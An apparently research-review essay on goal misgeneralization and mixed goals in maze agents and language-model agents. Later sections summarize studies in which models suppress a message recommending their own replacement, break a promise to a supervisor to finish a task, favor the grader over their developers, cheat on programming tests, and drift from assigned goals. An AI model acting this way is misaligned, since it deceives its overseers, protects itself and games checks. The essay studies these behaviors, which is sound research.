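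Turner mainly argued that the original network was already strong enough. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. That answers the objection that the network was too small for its task. But Max H was predicting which policy a better learner would find among the many that master the training mazes. None of those mazes contained cheese far from the corner, so even an excellent learner would get no reward for learning to seek it there.

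DreamerV3's design could support either side. Because the mouse earns reward by touching the cheese, the model of the environment might learn that this is true wherever the cheese is. However, the network that chooses actions trains on imagined runs that start from real training experience, where the cheese is always near the corner. In a test maze, it chooses moves without searching ahead through the model, as Max H explained when Turner raised the question. It would therefore have to generalize to distant cheese much as the original network did.

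Max H offered a small bounty for the experiment, but nobody appears to have reported running it. The nearest evidence comes from a different task in *Learning Spatial and Temporal Hierarchies* (2023), where DreamerV3 had to find a white tile in mazes of 9 to 20 rooms without initially knowing its own position or the tile's. It did poorly, which the paper attributes to overfitting because the agent didn't adapt to unfamiliar room layouts and tile positions. This is only slight evidence against Max H's view, because the paper promotes a rival method and an agent that can't find a hidden tile may just be bad at exploring.

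### A larger region for the cheese

Enlarging the region where the cheese can appear makes the training more varied. Among Langosco and colleagues' agents, those trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. Max H guessed that the agent trained on the 15×15 region would succeed more than 95 percent of the time. Turner replied with a graph of the results and called this a "nice prediction".

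Max H conceded that the 15×15 agent is a poor test of generalization. Its training region covers all of any maze up to that size and 36 percent of the largest mazes, whereas a 5×5 region covers only 4 percent of the largest. Even so, Turner found a few videos in which this agent missed the cheese, and recalled that it had gone up and to the right. A few videos aren't enough to tell whether this was a remaining tendency to head for the corner or ordinary error, although Mini and colleagues' regressions suggest that agents trained on other regions respond to much the same distances as the original agent.

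A higher success rate also doesn't show that the corner tendency has gone. In the additive model described earlier, suppose the corner tendency keeps its score of 2 while the score for distant cheese rises from 0.5 to 5. The probability of turning toward the cheese then rises from 18 to 95 percent. The agent would seem to pursue only cheese, but in a maze without cheese it would head for the corner as before. Running the 15×15 agent in mazes without cheese would test whether the tendency remains.

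Even with a larger region, the cheese is closer to the top right than it would be by chance. To break this link more thoroughly, Max H suggested either adding a second region in the bottom-right corner or scattering 25 possible cheese squares across the maze. Max H and Turner agreed that enough variety would probably work but disagreed about how much was needed. Turner guessed that an agent trained on two corners would, when it missed the cheese, end up far to the right and either high or low, but thought the scattered squares had a good chance of producing something closer to an agent drawn to cheese everywhere.

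### A few levels where the goals disagree

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of the levels for each. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of levels made agents miss it and run to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

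The maze agent had also seen its target in many places within a small region, yet its behavior stayed mixed. One possible reason is that CoinRun's view follows the character, so a nearby coin looks much the same anywhere in the level. The maze agent sees the whole maze, so it can learn to behave differently depending on how far the cheese is from the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much training variety is enough in three games on 13×13 grids: cheese against a corner, cheese against a dish, and keys against chests. They set the share of training levels that separate the two goals at 0 percent, at values from 0.001 to 10 percent, and at 100 percent. They tested the agents on levels that usually separate the goals.

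They also proved that training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal when such levels are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of levels, a policy that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best, so training may accept it.

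The same reasoning allows for mixed behavior. If the cheese is away from the corner in 10 percent of levels, a policy that always goes to the corner could lose 0.1, which is too much. But a policy that misses the cheese in only a fifth of those levels loses at most 0.02. More varied training should therefore shrink the set of levels where the agent goes wrong before eliminating it.

One remedy is to train more on levels where the agent does badly. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its return and the best possible return. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever it could have reached cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training, which draws levels in fixed proportions, with two methods that favor high-regret levels. Prioritized level replay stores these levels and reuses them in training. ACCEL also makes altered copies of them.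 In the main experiments, the alterations did not change whether the goals conflicted.

| Game | Share of disagreeing levels that standard training needed | Result with regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and corner | About 10% | All worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese and dish | About 1% | The best worked at every share above zero, down to 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | The best worked down to 0.001%, but one did worse than standard training |

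The best method was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each level. In practice the best possible return is usually unknown, so they also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had achieved in each level. This failed badly with keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so this method underestimated its regret there and ACCEL neglected those levels.

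The thresholds depend on details of the game. The agents received the dish's position in six separate input channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When both had one channel, even standard training was fairly robust with very few disagreeing levels. With 0.1 percent disagreeing levels in the dish game, standard training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when it continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

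### Partial success within one agent

These agents earned returns between complete failure and complete success. Each reported score averages over many levels and several training runs, so it could come from agents that each sometimes seek the cheese and sometimes the corner, or from some runs that produced cheese-seekers and others that produced corner-seekers. The second possibility is realistic, because agents in the color experiments differed greatly by random seed.

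The maps of success by cheese position described earlier each show a single agent. Agents trained with a larger share of disagreeing levels or a better method found the cheese in more positions, but some still missed it in certain positions. At least some of the partial success therefore came from individual agents succeeding or failing depending on where the cheese was.

The maps are less informative about any one square. The researchers ran each agent for 512 steps per cheese position, which is only four episodes if the mouse never finds the cheese and each episode times out at 128 steps. The color of a square also doesn't show whether a mouse that missed the cheese went to the corner or got lost, but the high proxy returns described earlier suggest that in many of these misses the mouse went to the corner.

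### Training runs that settle and runs that don't

An agent's behavior can also look mixed because its training hasn't stabilized. Researchers have studied this most closely in small language models trained from scratch, where two rules that fit the same data stand in for two candidate goals.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models to turn statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce the same question for every training example, but different ones for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the other begins the question with "Doesn't". The models also practiced copying statements. Copying statements with a clause between the subject and its verb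 favored the correct rule, while copying statements with a clause at the end favored the other.

The researchers trained 50 random seeds on each of five mixtures of these statements and tested each run every 2,000 steps. All the models did perfectly on familiar kinds of sentences. On sentences that separate the rules, every stable run ended at either 0 or 100 percent correct. Unstable runs, which were more common when the data supported both rules, swung back and forth throughout training. A model from one of these runs could give a mixed result in one test and a different result a few thousand steps later. Testing saved copies of the maze agent from late in its training would show whether its mixed behavior is stable.

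Qin and colleagues found that runs were least stable at intermediate levels of variety. They varied the number of sentence structures in the copying data that favored the correct rule. With at least 50 structures, the models reliably settled on that rule, and with 5 to 20 they were often unstable. With fewer than five, they were stable but applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen.

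This last outcome is a stable mixture similar to the maze agent's. That agent trained on mazes with widely varied walls, but the cheese's position relative to the corner varied very little. If the comparison holds, moderately more varied cheese positions might make the agent's behavior less consistent between training runs, and further variety might then make it more consistent.

A model can also use one rule on familiar inputs and another elsewhere. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 models to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules, one that counts opening and closing parentheses and one that checks whether they nest properly. On strings that separate the rules, most models fell into groups that followed one or the other, but a third group looked only at the first symbol. The models in the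 third group can't have used that shortcut on the training data, because it would have been right only 75 percent of the time and they were at least 99 percent accurate.

Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. The maze agent's attraction to the corner could be a similar leftover. The shortcut determined behavior only in single-layer models trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small. But adding layers didn't reliably help models learn the more sophisticated nesting rule, since two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer ones.

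*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) provides better evidence that size matters. Early in training, a model with 11.5 million parameters learned to follow a girl's name with "she", and was right 94 percent of the time on new examples. By step 3,500 it was almost always wrong because it predicted the more common "he" instead, even though the training data still contained evidence for the rule. The same rise and fall occurred in small models from Pythia, a public family of language models, but it was milder in larger ones and had disappeared by 410 million parameters.

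Li and Sreedhar also found that rules are easier to destroy than to restore. Changing the evidence for "she" into evidence for "he" destroyed the rule, but adding a lot of supporting evidence to that data did not reliably restore it. When they gradually changed the evidence for another rule, "an" before vowels, average accuracy fell in steps from 96 percent to zero. They classified ten of the twelve runs at intermediate levels as unstable, which fits Qin and colleagues' finding that conflicting evidence can keep a model from settling.

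These models learn from fixed text with a correct answer for every example. A maze agent's choices determine which situations it learns from, so an early habit could keep producing the experience that sustains it. We can therefore use the results for text to decide what to look for in agents, but not to estimate how often it happens.

### Whether long tasks favor a single goal

The mazes are short, and the agent's mixture barely hurt its performance in training. A common argument in AI safety is that a mixture would hurt performance more on long, difficult tasks. A large engineering project runs into many unforeseen obstacles, and only an agent that returns to the same target after each one will finish. An agent that succeeds at such projects should therefore behave as though it wants particular outcomes, whatever its internal workings.

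Training on long tasks would strongly favor agents that persist. An agent that abandons its target with probability 0.05 at each obstacle would complete 60 percent of tasks with 10 obstacles but only 0.6 percent of tasks with 100.

However, the argument doesn't establish that they would persist in the intended goal, or in only one. It allows for an agent that pursues several goals that happened to coincide with success in training. People, for example, pursue good meals, warmth and admiration despite many obstacles, and all of these helped their ancestors have descendants.

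Turner made a related point to Max H, writing that "shard agents can be very consequentialist". An agent can choose actions by predicting their consequences without pursuing the same objective in every situation. A mouse might plan a route to the cheese in one maze, replanning at every blocked corridor until it got there, and then pursue the corner just as persistently in the next maze. Such an agent never abandons a target partway, so the calculation above doesn't count against it.

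Training on long tasks would discourage a mixture more if the agent's aims change during a task than if they change only between tasks. A long task takes the agent through many situations. If its interest in the cheese depends on distance, that interest will change as it walks, and it may turn back halfway, which training would penalize. Training would put much less pressure on aims that differ from one task to the next, and none on a tendency that becomes active only in situations training never included.

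Max H expected that by the time agents reached human-level ability, or even earlier, treating them as pursuing consequences would predict their behavior better than shard theory. Turner offered to bet against this, and thought shards better described both GPT-4 and people. The two never agreed on terms. Researchers could test the underlying question by training otherwise similar agents on short and long tasks, then counting how often each agent changes target within an episode and how often its target differs between episodes. If long tasks reduced only the changes within episodes, the agents would have become more persistent, but their goals would be no less mixed.

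## Mixed results in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, and it gets at least part of its goal from a prompt. When a maze agent goes to the wrong target, the cause must be its training or the test, but a language-model agent may also do so because of how its instructions were worded.

### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as a grid of symbols, reasoned briefly in writing, and named one move at a time. Its instructions were to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

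In some mazes, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. Only about 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal, but 75 percent of those went toward the key. In mazes with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

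These figures are hard to judge without benchmarks. In open space, about half of the possible moves bring an agent nearer to any given square, so 75 percent is less striking than it sounds. The two-path results should be compared with how often the agent takes the same path when the key is missing. The researchers ran matched mazes without the key but don't report this number. They do report success rates of 71.4 percent with the key and 75.5 percent without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, the difference is about four runs and could easily be chance. The agent's routes with and without the key overlapped by only 66 percent on average, but two runs without a key might overlap just as little, because the model samples its answers.

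If the attraction is real, all three readings can explain it. The researchers favor the reading based on competing tendencies. They conjecture that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes outweighs the goal in the prompt.

The agent may instead have one goal that nobody listed, such as "reach the goal quickly, and pick up the key if the detour is small". In the two-path mazes the key requires no detour, so an agent with this goal would follow its instructions perfectly and still take the key every time. It might have inferred such a goal from the prompt by concluding that it was playing a game in which keys are valuable.

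The prompt could also be at fault, because a reader could take parts of it as a hint to collect the key. It explained how keys and doors work even when the maze had no door, included an example maze with both, and stated at every step whether the agent was carrying a key. It also included an instruction to fetch the key *if* a door blocks the path, but the researchers had set the model's reasoning effort to low because otherwise it often failed to finish reasoning about large mazes.

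Changing the prompt and the object separately would help to distinguish these explanations:

| Change | Learned pull toward keys | Inferred task that includes the key | Hint in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the object a key, but leave out the instructions about keys and doors | Still attracted | Probably still attracted, if the agent recognizes the game | Not attracted |
| Keep the instructions, but give the key's function to an object with a made-up name | Not attracted | Attracted | Attracted |
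| Keep the instructions, and add that this maze has no door and the key does nothing | Still attracted | Not attracted | Less attracted |

Each version would also need a matched maze with an empty square in place of the object. The existing control can show at most that the key changes the agent's route, but not why it does.

### What the agent seems to believe about the maze

In mazes without keys, the agent chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time on 7×7 grids and 79 percent of the time on 15×15 grids. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. After the researchers accounted for grid size and wall density, distance mattered mainly on the larger grids. Each maze contained only one target, so competition between targets can't explain the decline. Because accuracy was measured on single moves, the decline points to a limit on the agent's ability rather than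 to accumulated errors.

The researchers also checked whether the agent's mistakes were consistent with its internal representation of the maze. They trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it started reasoning. A small neural network identified the squares with about 70 percent accuracy, compared with 39 percent for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but showed the walls imprecisely.

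They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 58 percent of the agent's mistakes would have been correct on that map. This resembles Everitt and colleagues' correction for limited ability, but it corrects for mistaken beliefs instead. Even a map unrelated to the agent's choices would make some mistakes look right. In mazes without loops, where only one move is best, that might be perhaps a quarter of them. The actual figure in those mazes was 37 percent, so beliefs explain fewer of the mistakes than the average suggests.

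It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes detect. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the chosen move never changed in 456 attempts, but it always changed when they replaced the activations in all layers. Because the probes covered only mazes without keys, they can't show whether the model believed that the useless key had a use.

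### Twelve features of a situation

A single maze game is a narrow basis for conclusions about language models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In each workplace, the model could do something "unsanctioned", meaning something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers registered their main questions and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

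They randomly varied twelve features of the situation across 628,653 runs. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that pursues its own ends:

- whether the prompt gave the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what the people around it wanted
- whether someone planned to replace or restrict it
- whether people would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
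- whether people could read its reasoning

The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned actions, to act independently or consult people, and to reason in a certain way, plus the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag in which the model wrote its reasoning.

A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misbehavior. To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much the strategic features alone improved the model's fit ($A'$), how much the others alone did ($B'$), and how much all twelve did together ($C'$). The strategic share is

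$$\frac{A'-B'+C'}{2C'}.$$

If the improvements were 60, 50 and 100, for example, the share would be 110/200, or 55 percent. The actual share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30 and 70 percent for most of the 17 models with enough data. More capable models didn't have consistently higher or lower shares. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, now have stronger successors.

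Among the strategic features, giving the model a goal and creating a conflict over it had the largest effects. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, each multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 percent to about 14 percent. Where either feature had a clear effect on a model in a given workplace, it increased misbehavior in 92 percent of cases.

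The most influential non-strategic features were instructions, and a model that behaves better when told not to act against people's wishes is responding to something relevant. The date and the name of the tag, which should be irrelevant, had small effects. The even split therefore doesn't mean that half of the misbehavior is random. The split also depends on which features the researchers chose, as they acknowledge.

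The amount of irrelevant material had a less uniform effect. Adding more increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and made almost no difference in Google's. An agent that misbehaves only to achieve some end has no direct reason to respond to extra emails, but they could still change its behavior without changing its goal. A less attentive model could miss the opportunity to misbehave because of limited competence rather than a different goal. Extra emails could also make the situation look more or less like a test, or weaken the influence of the model's instructions.

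The most direct test of goal pursuit was whether misbehavior depended on its consequences, which had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent parts of the story than to results, but note that the models may have missed the consequences because the descriptions were often subtle. Their regression also assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others, whereas an agent with a goal should care whether an action works mainly when the action would serve that goal. If effectiveness doubled the odds of misbehavior during a conflict and otherwise did nothing, and half the runs had a conflict, the regression would show that effectiveness multiplied the odds by only about 1.4.

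Models can have a harmless reason for acting very differently when goals conflict. In one workplace scenario, a user asked the assistant to email an objection to a purchase of computer chips before a deadline. Recent Claude models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and the study counted this as misbehavior.

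The situations were also unusual. Models rarely misbehaved in the first versions, so the researchers revised them until more did, testing each revision on random combinations of features to avoid favoring any one explanation. Misbehavior still varied widely between versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89 percent of runs in one version of an email scenario but almost never in two others, where it had the opportunity to leak information, so a single misbehavior rate would be a poor guide to its behavior in either case.

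### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A language model could also learn to pursue high scores. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its answers, and a model that tries to score well may behave exactly like one that tries to do what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate these two goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide its behavior.

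Telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it or may recognize that it is being tested. The researchers instead instilled the belief by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy the behavior from them.

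One belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style, it may infer that users prefer it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So the researchers trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers style $f$ and a rival authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the measure is the difference between the log-odds that each uses $f$:

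$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{rival wants } f),$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that use $f$ and $\operatorname{logit} R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$.

In the additive model described earlier, the grader's preference adds $w_G$ to the log-odds of the style it favors, and the rival's adds $w_D$ to the log-odds of the other style. With a baseline of $b$, the two copies have log-odds of $b+w_G-w_D$ and $b-w_G+w_D$, so $\Delta=2(w_G-w_D)$. A gap near zero could therefore mean that neither preference affects the model's style or that both affect it strongly and equally.

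Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run in the development of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks and three matters of style, the model increasingly favored the grader over other authorities as training progressed. How much it favored one of the other authorities over another changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear in short programming problems but mixed in longer exercises where the model worked as an agent.

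The largest reported effect concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
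| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it was given any of the documents as after it was given those saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, so this invented belief didn't create its dishonesty. Instilling the opposite belief removed most of the dishonesty.

The method also identified models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. The method worked less well on a model that the researchers had trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers point out that the original model already favored the grader. Changes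 in the gap during training are therefore better evidence than its size in any one model.

These results show a degree of reward-seeking on certain tasks, not a single consistent goal of getting reward. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on particular kinds of input. A weak result can also reflect a failure of competence, because the models often failed to recall the invented facts in more complex tasks. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. As in the behavioral selection model, very different motivations can lead to the same reward.

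### Goals that drift during a task

All of these tests compare an agent's choices across situations. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues instead followed agents through one long task. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. No stock was good for both goals. During the 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news that pushed it toward the other goal but never included an instruction to switch.

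All four models drifted from their assigned goal to some extent, though much less when the prompt called it their "one and only goal". In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. Most models did worse the longer the first phase lasted, and often failed to sell the stocks they had already bought. At the end, some described their goal as a mixture of making profit and cutting emissions.

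To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much smaller in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the agent's portfolio but erased its record of the first phase, drift no longer grew with the length of that phase. The models seem to have continued the pattern of their own earlier actions.

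Unlike the maze agent, a language model rereads the transcript of its earlier actions before each new one. Because the transcript is part of the situation it responds to, its behavior can change during a task while its policy stays the same. On the competing-tendencies view, as examples accumulate, an inclination to continue the pattern grows stronger relative to the inclination to follow instructions. An agent with a single goal that isn't among the candidates, such as doing whatever the fund appears to be doing, would behave similarly.

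Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. But many of them drifted when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o mini, that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In a simulated emergency room, where agents set the order of a queue of patients, most newer models recovered after taking over, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

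Some of this drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini often failed to follow its goal perfectly after a takeover, but followed it perfectly and consistently once the prompt explained that it had to use its entire budget, including money in stocks it already held. In another test, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. That looks like a compromise between two goals, but it could also happen if an agent pursued the right goal and neglected to sell.

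The scoring adds a further ambiguity. Menon and colleagues measure drift as

$$0.5-0.5\times\frac{\text{money in the right stocks}-\text{money in the wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}.$$

An agent scores 0 if it invests everything correctly and 1 if it invests everything wrongly. An agent that splits its money evenly and one that buys nothing both score 0.5. An average score can also hide a split between runs. When the researchers reversed the assigned goal partway through a run, models almost always pursued one goal or the other rather than a mixture.

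### Motives as a structure

Some alignment researchers propose describing a model's motives as a structure instead of a list of goals. On this view, a model's goals in one conversation come from more stable drives and values, and from priorities that determine which of these takes precedence when they conflict. For example, a model might want to be helpful but stop helping when that would cause enough harm. Researchers would try to infer these priorities from behavior, internal activations and experiments, and then predict when one motive will override another.

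This suits language models better than asking which single goal they have, but it is as flexible as the additive model and needs similar restrictions. The contrastive method is one way to test it, because Højmark and colleagues measured the gap for every pair of four authorities. If each authority has a fixed influence on the model, the gaps should add up. A model that favors the grader over users by 3 and users over the leadership by 1 should favor the grader over the leadership by 4. If it doesn't, at least one authority's influence depends on which other authority it is paired with, and a fixed ranking of motives would not be enough to predict the model's behavior.
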